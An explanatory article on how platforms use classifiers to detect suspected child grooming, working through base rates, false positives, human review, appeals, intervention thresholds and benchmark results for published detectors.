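# Human review, appeals and audits when software acts on suspected child grooming

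## How software detects suspected grooming and what it can then do

Grooming is building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. It happens in families, schools and clubs, and online wherever adults and children can message one another, such as on social networks, in games and in livestreaming apps. The companies that run these services use software to look for it. Some of this software only points a human moderator to a conversation, while some acts by itself to warn the child, stop messages, suspend an account or trigger a report to the authorities. Both kinds make mistakes, which can leave a child in contact with an abuser or mark an innocent person as one. How much human checking the software needs depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake and how each action affects the people involved.

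Laws also call grooming "solicitation" or "online enticement". Greijer and Doek (2025), in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, define it by four elements: contact with a child, the use of technology if the grooming happens online, an intent to lure or incite the child, and sexual activity of any kind, online or in person, as the aim. The last element is broader than in the Lanzarote Convention, a 2007 Council of Europe treaty, which covers only cases in which the adult proposes a meeting and takes concrete steps towards it. Greijer and Doek object that many groomers never intend to meet the child. They want sexual images, and the abuse takes place entirely online. A detector that flagged only proposed meetings would miss those cases.

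*Online Grooming*, a 2022 paper from the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, sets out a widely known five-stage account of grooming. The adult first makes friendly contact, often in a public space such as a game or a comment thread. The talk then moves to a private channel and grows more personal. The adult finds out how closely anyone supervises the child, presses for secrecy and exclusivity, and finally brings in sexual topics, which lead to a request for images or a meeting. Real cases often depart from this order. A coach or a friend's parent, whom the child already trusts, can skip the first stage, and the process may take hours or years. Greijer and Doek add that offenders now often seek quick leverage over a child instead of trust, though their evidence for this is a British police assessment from 2013.

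### One conversation, from first signal to appeal

In an invented case, a twelve-year-old girl plays an online game in which players build houses. A user who gave his age as 24 and opened his account nine days ago praises one of her houses in the public chat, then messages her privately. Over two weeks he asks about school and her parents, asks which evening they will be out, requests some photos and tells her to keep this between the two of them.

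The simplest way for software to detect suspected grooming is a list of keywords, which produces many false alarms because it matches words regardless of their meaning. Developers can also train a text classifier on conversations that people have labelled as grooming or harmless, and it then rates new conversations by how closely they resemble each group. The Tech Coalition described such classifiers as novel in 2022, but eSafety's *Designing for Safety* (2026), a toolkit from Australia's online safety regulator, lists them among the industry's common tactics. One product in the toolkit, Safer Predict by the US nonprofit Thorn, rates single lines as well as whole conversations. Other systems, such as Roblox's Sentinel, follow a user's messages over time.

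Software can also check how new the account is, how far apart the two stated ages are, how many children the adult writes to and whether he lives near them. The Tech Coalition found that such behavioural signals raise general suspicion but do not reliably reveal grooming, since a company that cannot read the conversation can hardly confirm what is happening in it. The girl might also report the man, although shame and fear of retaliation keep many children from reporting. Another company might have passed on a warning about his account through Lantern, a programme in which platforms share signals of child sexual exploitation.

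The software computes a score from these signals, typically between 0 and 1. The company sets a threshold, and the system flags or acts on anything that scores above it. A flag marks a conversation or account as possibly involving grooming. In an example from TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety workers, the system automatically removes content that scores above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. These figures illustrate moderation in general, and TSPA does not recommend them for grooming. A company may choose its thresholds based on how many false alarms it will tolerate or how many reviewers it has.

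Suppose the conversation about the houses scores 0.93. It joins a queue for a moderator to read. The review takes a long time, according to the Tech Coalition. The moderator has to estimate both people's ages, sometimes in a language the moderator doesn't speak fluently, and compare the exchange with the company's grooming policy. Someone must also have the authority to act on the result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, advises companies to decide in advance who reviews reports, who escalates urgent ones and who may decide what action to take against a user.

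The moderator suspends the account, and the man receives a notice that probably tells him little. TSPA explains that companies usually withhold the details of their models and signals so that violators cannot exploit them. In a grooming case, a detailed notice could also alert an offender before the police have secured evidence. The man appeals, writing that he is the girl's cousin and that they were planning a surprise party for her parents. Neither the classifier nor the moderator had this information, because no message in the conversation mentioned it. TSPA regards appeals against automated decisions as crucial because nearly every such system has a known error rate. It notes that companies automate appeals less than other steps, since appeals serve as a check on the rest. If the company believes the cousin, it restores his account. The reinstatement rate is the share of appeals that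 end this way.

### The vocabulary of error

The cousin's case is a false positive, which means the system flags or acts on an innocent conversation or account. A false negative is a grooming case that the system misses, such as one where the groomer's messages score just under the threshold.

Recall is the share of real grooming cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that really are grooming. Readers of company statistics often confuse precision with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent conversations that the system flags. A moderator can use precision to judge how far to trust a flag, while an ordinary user can use the false positive rate to judge how likely the system is to flag a harmless chat. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector because, by Bayes' rule, precision also depends on the base rate,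 which is the share of all examined conversations that are grooming.

Lowering the threshold lets the system find more real cases, but it usually also flags more innocent people. Raising it has the opposite effect. These figures are hard to interpret unless the company also states what it counted, since a detector that does well on whole conversations may do badly on single messages.

### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a known image

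Platforms have a much older and more dependable tool, hash matching, for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of abuse. The software reduces a file to a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with those of known abuse material. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies, and perceptual hashes also find resized, cropped or rotated copies. In both cases a person has already judged the original image, so the software only has to recognise it. Even so, the social app Yubo always pairs its hash databases with human review, according to its *Safety Hub*.

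Hash matching rarely helps against grooming, because groomers work mostly through text and a photo that a child has just taken is not in any database. It can help when an adult sends the child known abuse material, which some do to make sexual behaviour seem normal. Otherwise, software has to judge words, and the same words can be harmless or dangerous. In an interview with the moderation company Checkstep, Lauren Tharp of the Tech Coalition gave the example of someone asking to meet on Friday, which is normal on a dating app but may be a warning sign on a children's game. The Tech Coalition's example of a false positive is a grandfather asking his grandson for photos from the beach. A classifier correctly detects a large age gap and a request for images from a child, but the request is harmless.

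Software often has to rely on uncertain ages, because most services take the date of birth that a user enters. The Tech Coalition cites a survey by Thorn in which 85% of minors said that their friends pretend to be older online, and a groomer may pose as a child. The recorded ages may therefore show a large gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Some offenders are also children. eSafety reports that, according to police in England and Wales, children commit about half of the child sexual abuse and exploitation offences that police there investigate. Not all of these offences involve grooming, but a detector designed to find adults who write to children will miss many of those that do.

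The hardest part of detecting grooming is catching it early enough. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of grooming research, describes a staged process whose early steps look like ordinary friendliness unless one knows the context and the sequence. If a system waits for the later steps, the child may already have been harmed. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) points out that most earlier detectors identify grooming only after the conversation is complete, and that researchers usually label whole chats without marking which messages were dangerous. Moderators may also lack the earlier context. The nonprofit Thorn warns in *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026) that sexualised contact may develop along a pathway and still reach a platform's staff as one isolated violation. If the contact has moved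 from a game to a messaging app, each company has only part of the record.

### What a platform can do about a flag

A protective intervention is any step a service takes to protect a child from a suspected groomer. The table lists the main ones, roughly from mild to severe. The last column gives the usual arrangement, but companies differ.

| Intervention | Who is affected | Can the company undo it? | Who usually decides |
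|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the child | The child; the adult may never learn of it | There is little to undo, though a false alarm may frighten the child | Software |
| Limit on messages from adults to minors | One flagged adult, or every adult and child under a general rule | Yes, by changing the setting | Software, under a standing rule |
| Temporary pause | The account holder and his or her contacts | It ends by itself | Often software |
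| Block between two accounts | Both users | Yes | One of the users, or software or a moderator |
| Suspension | The account holder and his or her contacts | Yes, after review or appeal | Software at very high scores, otherwise a moderator |
| Permanent ban | The account holder, and other users of a banned device | Only if an appeal succeeds | Usually a person |
| Alert to a parent | The child, the parent and the suspected adult | No | Software under the family's settings, or a moderator |
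| Report to NCMEC or the police | The suspected adult, the child and both families | No; the company can only send a correction | Usually a person, after confirming the flag |

The mildest measures do not involve accusing anyone. Some companies show users under 18 a caution notice before they reply to an adult they may not know. Others block messages from strangers to children's accounts by default. eSafety considers this most effective when the service can reliably establish users' ages.

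When a user tries to find child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. These steps target people who look for abuse material, but a company could also use them against suspected grooming.

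Blocks, suspensions and bans can all serve as a cut-off, an intervention that ends or blocks contact between two accounts. The Tech Coalition mentions that a company may withdraw a feature from either the groomer or the minor, so a child may lose a feature because they were targeted.

A milder action can be harder to undo than a more severe one. A platform can restore a suspended account within an hour, but it cannot undo what a family learns from an alert to a parent, even though the alert leaves the adult's access intact. The same is true of a report to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which tries to establish where the incident happened and makes the report available to the police there. Companies rarely hear what became of a report, according to the Tech Coalition, so they seldom find out that one was wrong. They also have a motive to report too much.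 In a case study in eSafety's toolkit, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, concedes that it and many others had come to report everything related to child sexual exploitation for fear of missing something. After Snap tightened its policies in 2024, its escalations to NCMEC fell by 49% within a year.

### Review before action and review after action

Under review before action, an intervention takes effect only after a person confirms the flag. Under review after action, it takes effect at once and a person checks it later. In the invented case, review before action spares the cousin a suspension if the moderator reads the conversation correctly. Had he been a groomer, though, he could have kept contacting the girl while the case waited for review. Review after action ends the contact immediately, but an innocent cousin stays suspended until someone checks the case.

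The Tech Coalition says people must still review a possible grooming case after a classifier flags it. Yubo requires human experts to confirm certain classifications before an action becomes final, wording that leaves room for a provisional measure in the meantime. A company can combine automatic action with human review, for instance by immediately holding back messages between two accounts but leaving the decision to ban or report to a moderator.

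The choice between review before and after action matters more for software than for people because software repeats its errors. According to TSPA, on one day in March 2021 Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours because their tweets contained the word "Memphis". Outsiders never learned exactly which automated rule had failed. Staff reviewing the suspensions afterwards could have shortened them but not prevented them.

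## What follows from the rarity of grooming

Nearly all conversations on a large service are harmless, so even a detector that rarely flags a harmless conversation can produce far more false flags than true ones. The ratio of false to true flags follows from Bayes' rule.

### From error rates to precision

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N conversations, bN are grooming, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

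precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A hypothetical service examines 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is grooming. Its detector has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 980 of the 1,000 grooming conversations and misses 20. It also flags 49,995 of the 9,999,000 innocent ones. Precision is 980 divided by 50,975, or 1.9%, so a moderator who opens a flag at random has only about a 1 in 52 chance of seeing grooming.

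*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of software that US courts use to predict violent reoffending, uses a more convenient form of the same rule. Recall divided by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a grooming conversation than an innocent one. For this detector, the ratio is 196. Multiplying the odds of grooming before a flag, 1 to 9,999, by 196 gives odds of roughly 1 to 51 after it. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 9,999. At 98% recall, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.01%, which would produce 980 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. A precision of 90% would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 92,000.

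People can misread a detector's score in the same way. The invented conversation about the houses scored 0.93, which does not mean a 93% chance of grooming. Suppose the developer trained the classifier on data in which half the conversations were grooming, and the scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.93 corresponds to a probability of about 0.13% on a service where 1 in 10,000 conversations is grooming. The company can rescale the scores to fit its real traffic. But Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged as long as it keeps the scores in the same order, so the detector separates groomers from innocent users no better than before.

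The base rate depends on what one counts. *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, from heise online, adapts a calculation that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made for single messages to 2 billion WhatsApp messages a day in Germany. If one message in a million contains grooming or CSAM and a scanner classifies 99.9% of messages correctly, it finds 1,998 of the 2,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags almost 2 million others.

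Grooming is much more common when counted per child than per conversation. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022), in *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 and estimated that adults had groomed 5.4% of them online before they turned 18. The survey had a cumulative response rate of only 1%, and its broad definition of grooming includes unwanted sexual questions from an adult, as well as sexual conversations that the young person wanted with an adult at least five years older. Even so, 5.4% of children could be groomed while very few conversations are grooming. If every child had 1,000 conversations, and 5.4% of children had one that was grooming, about 1 conversation in 18,500 would be grooming. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is still an assumption, but it is not an extreme one.

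### What human review adds, and how long it takes

Suppose the invented service sends every flag to a moderator, who confirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The moderator confirms 882 grooming cases and about 2,500 innocent ones. Precision rises from 1.9% to only 26%, so nearly three in four confirmed cases are still innocent. The moderator also dismisses 98 real cases that the software had found.

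A second moderator with the same error rates would raise precision to 86% if the two made their mistakes independently, but they probably would not, since both would read the same messages. New information, such as the cousin's appeal, would help more than another reading.

Reviewing all 50,975 flags at five minutes each takes about 4,250 hours, or nearly five hours for each real case confirmed. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the service would need about 530 moderators working eight-hour days on nothing else. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, review takes 165 hours, and precision after review is about 95%. Under these assumptions, improving the detector helps far more than adding a second reader.

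A company that cannot hire enough moderators may instead raise the threshold for flagging. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson et al., 2021), a critique of scanning on users' own devices, warns that without human screening, a threshold high enough to keep the volume manageable would miss most of the serious alarms. The paper gives no figures for grooming but draws a comparison with child welfare work, where only 1% to 2% of cases involve an imminent risk of serious harm, so even correct flags would differ greatly in urgency.

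People outside the platform also have to review reports. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022), then technical directors at Britain's cybersecurity centre and its signals intelligence agency, object that critics often imagine software reporting people straight to the police. Usually a moderator, then NCMEC and then a national police agency each examine the case. These checks make a wrongful arrest less likely, but each one takes up someone's time. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes a German cybercrime unit whose 13 prosecutors each complete well over a thousand investigations a year. In 2024 they declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked innocent people's accounts to post abuse material. The software had detected real CSAM in those cases, so they are weak evidence about grooming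 detectors, but a prosecutor still had to read every referral before dropping it.

### Repeated checks on the same person

A false positive rate per conversation understates the risk to someone whose conversations the software checks for years. If each check has a chance p of a false flag and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in T checks is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Over 1,000 checks, that chance is about 9.5% if p is 0.01% and over 99% if p is 0.5%.

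In *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, White and Algeri (2022) apply this formula to US screening guidelines for eleven diseases. They estimate that a healthy woman who follows the guidelines has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her life, and a healthy man has a 38.9% chance. They assume that each test result is independent of the others.

In practice, the results of repeated tests depend on one another. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, a study of women who attended mammography screening, the false positive rate was 4.1% at the first visit and about half that at the second. The estimated chance of at least one false positive over ten visits was 18.2%, compared with 34% if the visits had been independent and all had the first visit's rate. The estimated risk was 45.2% for women with a history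 of a breast lump and 17.2% for the rest.

Grooming detectors are likely to repeat their mistakes too, because people often send similar messages. A swimming coach who arranges lifts with the same children every week writes much the same thing each time, so a detector that misjudges one message will probably misjudge the next. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) predicts errors mainly in sexual or intimate conversations and mentions that a system might wrongly accuse sex workers.

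Who is wrongly flagged depends on whether the errors are spread across users or concentrated on a few. With a million innocent users, 1,000 checks each and an error rate of 0.01%, the expected number of false flags is 100,000 in either case. If the checks are independent, about 95,000 people receive at least one. If all the errors fall on 1% of users, 10,000 people receive an average of ten each and everyone else receives none. A company that treats repeated flags as mounting evidence and bans people after the third would then ban innocent people because its software repeatedly misreads them. Abelson and colleagues reject counting strikes this way as too simple for child protection.

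### How certain a company should be before it acts

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is grooming, C the harm of acting against an innocent person and L the harm that the action prevents if the case is real. Acting prevents an expected harm of pL and causes an expected harm of (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

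The rule comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* to work out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick person and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same rule, with B in place of L and H in place of C.

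The values below are invented, in arbitrary units of harm.

| Intervention | Harm if wrongful (C) | Harm prevented if right (L) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the child | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Temporary hold on messages | 10 | 150 | 6% |
| Permanent ban | 300 | 200 | 60% |

A ban prevents about twice as much harm as a warning, but it does 300 times as much damage when it is wrong, so it needs far more certainty. With a precision of 1.9%, the invented service could justify a warning on every flag, because the warnings would prevent about 97,000 units of harm and cause 50,000. Bans on every flag would prevent 196,000 units and cause 15 million. Even after review raises precision to 26%, the service could justify only a hold.

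L should count only the harm that milder steps have not already prevented. If a hold on messages prevents 150 of the 200 units of harm, a ban prevents only 50 more, and the certainty needed to justify it rises from 60% to 86%. This is a strong argument for stopping the messages quickly and letting a person decide on the ban.

The rule also assumes that the harms do not change with the probability, as Djulbegovic and colleagues point out for medicine. In grooming cases they may change, because the child may already have sent images by the time the evidence is strong. If a ban at that point prevents 100 units of harm instead of 200, it is justified only if the reviewer is at least 75% certain.

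Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds because doctors can also order another test. The doctor leaves the patient alone below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests further between them. Human review is equivalent to the further test. TSPA's example of automatic removal at very high scores and review at somewhat lower ones has the same structure. But a company that sets its thresholds by how many reviewers it has leaves C and L out of the decision.

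Putting values on these harms would also help settle a stalled argument about scanning. When a group of academics opposed a proposed EU law on scanning private messages, partly because of false positives, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* replied that the academics never specified how many false positives would be acceptable. It argued that radar guns and airport scanners make mistakes too, and that institutions design procedures so that innocent people do not suffer for them. That reply is fair when a false flag leads only to a closer look. Wilde mentions experimental classifiers for seized images with false positive rates of 5% to 7%. Investigators accept these rates because missing evidence would be worse, but the same rates would be indefensible in software that bans people by itself.

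However, when *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* raised its detectors' thresholds to account for the harm of a false accusation, precision improved, but every model did worse on a measure that combines accuracy with speed.

### Services do not search at random

All these calculations assume that the software examines every conversation, but many services do not work that way. They can restrict detection to conversations between an adult and a minor, or to accounts that someone has reported. Heise online notes that medical screening is restricted in a similar way, with only people over 50 invited to bowel and breast cancer screening. Wilde, who opposes general scanning, agrees that the base rate depends on who is scanned and that this part of the problem can be eased.

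Narrowing the search has a large effect. If the invented service narrows its 10 million conversations to 100,000 without losing any of the 1,000 grooming cases, the base rate rises to 1 in 100. The same detector then produces 980 true flags and 495 false ones, a precision of 66%. Reviewing them takes 123 hours instead of 4,250 and raises precision to 97%. Calculations that treat all private messages as one pool are therefore of little use for assessing a service that narrows its search this well.

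The 66% depends on the false positive rate staying at 0.5%, but that rate would probably rise, because narrowing removes the easiest innocent conversations, such as those between adults about work, and keeps children's conversations with grandfathers, coaches and cousins. If the detector flags 5% of the innocent conversations that remain, precision drops to 17%. Pollanen shows a related effect in a model of policing. When innocent people in one group accumulate more recorded risk markers, flags in that group are less precise even if its base rate is the same. Adults who write to many children for good reasons could be such a group.

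A base rate of 1 in 100 may also be too high for adult-minor pairs in general, because children write to many relatives and teachers. Levy and Robinson take Facebook's share of scam, spam, fake and hijacked accounts to be about 5%, and expect the share of accounts linked to child abuse to be orders of magnitude smaller. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes*, a survey of 4,918 men in Australia, Britain and the United States, found that 6.0% had engaged in online sexual offending against children, but this figure cannot serve as a detector's base rate. It is a share of men, not of accounts or conversations, and it covers more than grooming.

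Narrowing also misses real cases. A filter for adult-minor pairs fails when the service has the wrong ages. Age checks are spreading, but PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, which covers research by Britain's communications regulator, reports that only 51% of children aged 8 to 17 on popular services said a service had asked them to prove their age, and 5% said they had bypassed a check. The filter also excludes contact between minors. In Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety*, 21% of minors reported an online sexual interaction with another minor, and 22% reported one with someone they believed to be an adult. Not all of these interactions were abusive.

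Looking only for strangers would be worse. In Finkelhor and colleagues' survey, about 80% of the young people whom an adult had groomed online knew the adult offline, and only 19% reported someone they knew solely from the internet. Most of the adults were between 18 and 25, so a filter for large age gaps would miss many of them too.

User reports raise the base rate of grooming among the cases reviewed, but some victims are less likely to report than others. Levy and Robinson argue that reports come only from children who are mature enough to see the value of reporting and are not under the offender's control. Thorn's *1 in 3 young boys are targeted online* reports that boys are significantly less likely than girls to seek help or disclose harmful experiences. TSPA notes that some users also file false reports to harass others.

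Suppose the filter keeps only 600 of the 1,000 grooming cases, in a pool of 60,000 conversations. Precision is still 66% and recall within the pool is still 98%, but the system now misses 412 cases instead of 20. The company can discover most of the missed cases only by checking conversations outside the pool. If it narrowed the search for holds and bans but not for warnings, the detector would still trigger a warning in 392 of the 400 cases that the filter leaves out. It would also trigger warnings in about 49,700 innocent conversations outside the pool, so precision there would be 0.8%, just short of the 1% needed to justify a warning on the values above. To justify those warnings at the same recall, the company would have to bring the false positive rate outside the pool below about 0.39%.

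## What benchmark tests of detectors show

The invented detector in the previous section had a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Some published detectors reach similar figures on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled conversations that researchers use to compare methods. But most grooming benchmarks reuse the same set of old chats between offenders and adults posing as children, and the normal chats in these benchmarks are mostly between strangers.

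### Where the test conversations come from

The grooming chats come from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose trained volunteers pretended to be children in public chat rooms until 2019. The foundation published the volunteers' conversations with people who were later convicted. These chats became standard research material through PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), a contest in which research teams had to find the predators in a large set of chat logs and then identify the lines that revealed them as predators.

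The training data contained 66,914 conversations and 97,671 users, 142 of them predators, according to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, a paper by the University of Antwerp team. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, say that the organisers took the normal chats from IRC, a network of public chat rooms, and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. Some are sexual conversations between consenting adults, which are especially hard to tell from grooming. The organisers also split each chat wherever the users paused for more than 25 minutes, so nobody can follow a case from its first message.

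The winning team scored 0.93 out of 1 for finding predators, on a measure that combines precision and recall but favours precision. The best score for finding the lines that pointed to grooming was only 0.48, on a measure that favours recall. The team that won the first task scored 0.0002 on the second, though it may have put little work into it. A detector can evidently be good at finding predators but give a moderator little help in checking a flag.

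A second collection, ChatCoder2, contains 497 complete Perverted Justice chats but no normal ones. Annotators labelled the messages in 155 of the chats by phase of grooming. Vogt and colleagues created PANC to test how early a detector raises the alarm. It combines the complete grooming chats from ChatCoder2 with the pieces of normal chats from the PAN contest.

Their own detector reads 50 messages at a time, moves forward through the chat, and raises an alarm once about half of its last ten readings look like grooming. The best version used BERT-base, a language model from 2018, and raised the alarm after a median of 18 messages. To score accuracy and speed together, Vogt and colleagues used latency-weighted F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Each correct alarm also receives a penalty that depends on l, the number of messages before the alarm:

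penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

An alarm after the first message has no penalty, and the penalty approaches 1 the later the alarm comes. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty, and the final score is F1 multiplied by speed. The constant p sets how quickly the penalty grows, and by convention it is chosen so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median length of the grooming chats, which was 1,055 messages. Vogt and colleagues considered that far too late and chose 90 messages, by which point the median labelled chat contained about 20 grooming messages. The BERT-base detector had an F1 of 0.89 and a speed of 0.91, which gave it a final score of 0.81.

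This score is useful for ranking detectors but not for deciding when a company should act. A detector can offset more false alarms by being faster, and the amount of speed needed to offset a false alarm is unrelated to the harm that a false alarm does.

### Teaching a detector when to raise the alarm

When researchers label only whole chats, even a greeting counts as grooming if an offender wrote it. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* instead used ChatCoder2's labels for individual turns. It treated small talk and exchanges of personal information as harmless, and turns in which the offender introduced sexual topics or worked towards physical contact as risky.

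They trained their detector, SCoRL, in two steps. First, a language model learned to label each turn after reading it together with up to 50 earlier ones. Then the detector practised on whole chats by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. After every turn, it either kept reading or stopped and raised the alarm. The rewards were:

- for an alarm on a risky turn, the speed, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the chat goes on
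- for an alarm on a harmless turn, minus the speed
- for reaching the end of a normal chat without an alarm, +1
- for reaching the end of a grooming chat without an alarm, −1

Staying silent in a normal chat earns 1 plus the speed more than a false alarm, and a timely alarm in a grooming chat earns 1 plus the speed more than a miss. The reward therefore counts the two mistakes as about equally harmful. Under the rule in the previous section, equal harms mean acting at 50% certainty. That threshold is far too high for a warning and too low for the permanent ban in that section's example.

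The researchers tested SCoRL on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came on a risky turn. SCoRL's precision was 0.475, compared with 0.047 for the BERT-base method. When they kept only ten normal chats for each grooming chat, the same detector's precision rose to 0.819.

This strict measure combines two kinds of mistake: alarms in normal chats, and alarms in grooming chats before anything risky has happened. The paper also reports results on an older measure, which counts any alarm in a grooming chat as correct. On that measure, SCoRL had a recall of 0.986 and a precision of 0.548. It therefore caught 68 of the 69 grooming chats and raised about 124 alarms in total. The other 56 or so were in normal chats, a false positive rate of 0.48%. The table shows the same calculation for two other detectors in the paper.

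| Detector | Grooming chats caught, of 69 | Caught on a risky turn | False alarms, of 11,733 | Precision if 1 chat in 10,000 is grooming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base method of Vogt and colleagues | 69 | about 15 | about 252 | 0.5% |
| Turn labels only | 69 | about 22 | about 40 | 2.8% |
| SCoRL: turn labels and speed reward | 68 | 59 | about 56 | 2.0% |

Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the turn labels. The speed reward moved many more alarms to risky turns, but it added about 16 false alarms and one miss. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether software or a moderator acts on the alarm. If software holds back messages by itself, an early alarm in a real grooming chat may protect the child best. But a moderator who must confirm the same alarm would find nothing wrong yet and might dismiss it.

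Waiting, however, lets more risky messages through before the alarm. The researchers set the delay penalty for each grooming chat to reach 0.5 once 20 risky messages had accumulated. SCoRL's speed of 0.569 means that its median alarm came about 84% of the way to that point. A version with a constant reward, regardless of speed, raised the alarm about 40% of the way there, but its precision on the strict measure was only 0.158. A company that lets software pause a chat early and leaves any suspension to a person could use both kinds of detector.

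### From a test score to a live service

If 1 chat in 10,000 is grooming, SCoRL's precision is 2.0%, almost the same as the invented detector's 1.9%. Under the harm values used earlier, that precision would justify a warning, but not a hold on messages or a ban.

The precision reported for the BERT-base method depends heavily on what the researchers count. Vogt and colleagues reported 0.82 after cutting the long grooming chats into pieces, which made 11% of the test items positive. When the SCoRL researchers counted each grooming chat once, precision was 0.215, and when they also required the alarm to come on a risky turn, it was 0.047. However, the false positive rates calculated from the published figures are similar, at 2.6% for Vogt and colleagues and 2.1% for the SCoRL researchers.

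*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) reports how much recall fell on PANC when the researchers raised detectors' thresholds to reduce false positives. For a detector trained on messages that stayed on users' own devices, cutting the false positive rate from 3% to 1% lowered recall from 85% to 78%. For one trained on centrally collected messages, cutting the rate from 7% to 1% lowered recall from 95% to 83%. The researchers chose these thresholds using the same chats they used to measure the results, so a company that has to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Even with a 1% false positive rate, the first detector's precision on the invented service would be only 0.8%.

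The benchmarks are also too small to prove that a detector is good enough for severe automatic action. A detector that raised no false alarms in 11,733 normal chats could still, at 95% confidence, have a false positive rate of up to about 1 in 3,900. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were grooming, the detector's precision might be as low as 28%. The invented service needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 92,000 for a precision of 90%. Researchers would need about 276,000 normal chats without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

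The normal test chats are also short. They average 36 turns, while the grooming chats average 2,050, so the detector has far more chances to flag an offender than to wrongly flag an innocent person. A friendship with 2,050 turns is as long as 57 normal test chats. If SCoRL's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in such a friendship would be 24%, compared with 0.48% in a single test chat. Errors tend to repeat, which would lower the chance, but real friendships may also be harder to judge than chats between strangers. Vogt and colleagues could not measure accuracy on complete normal chats because no public collection contained them.

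### What 92% accuracy means

Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, pooled the results of earlier studies by type of algorithm. They report in the abstract that the multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, had the highest accuracy at 92%, but their table lists two methods at 94% and 95%.

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that a detector classifies correctly. It is a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other. About 3% of the conversations in the PAN data involve a predator, so a program that never flagged anything would be about 97% accurate there without detecting any grooming. Even if a detector correctly classified 92% of grooming conversations and 92% of harmless ones, only about 1 in 870 flagged conversations would be grooming if grooming made up 1 conversation in 10,000.

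The pooled precision figures, such as 0.86 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, are also hard to apply because the share of grooming differed between the studies' test sets. For every algorithm, at least 95% of the variation in accuracy between studies reflected real differences in data and methods rather than chance, so an average does not describe any particular detector. Companies most need the false positive rate, but Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues could not pool its complement, specificity, because it appeared only once in the studies they reviewed.

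F1 scores in the studies of support vector machines ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, which also suggests that the choice of chats matters a lot. The highest score came from a study that used the PAN data, and the lowest from one that used chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children. The MovieStarPlanet study was the only one Vogt and colleagues knew of that used real grooming chats, and its data are not public. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the gap does not measure the effect of real chats alone. Still, it is a good reason not to expect detectors to score as well on chats from a children's game as on the PAN data.

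### Tests of large language models

Newer models have nearly reached the maximum score on the PAN data. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model Meta released in September 2024, to identify predatory users, and it reached an F1 of 0.99. In their tests on whole conversations, grooming was easier to detect when the offender's tone was positive than when it was negative.

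A model with an F1 of 0.99 on a benchmark may perform worse elsewhere. Hamm and McKeever point out that the PAN organisers labelled chats by source, not content. Some Omegle chats may therefore contain grooming but be labelled harmless, and a model that flagged them correctly would lose points. A model could also score well by learning how Perverted Justice chats differ from chats on other sites. The test chats might also have been in its training data, because they were on the public web and developers train language models largely on online text.

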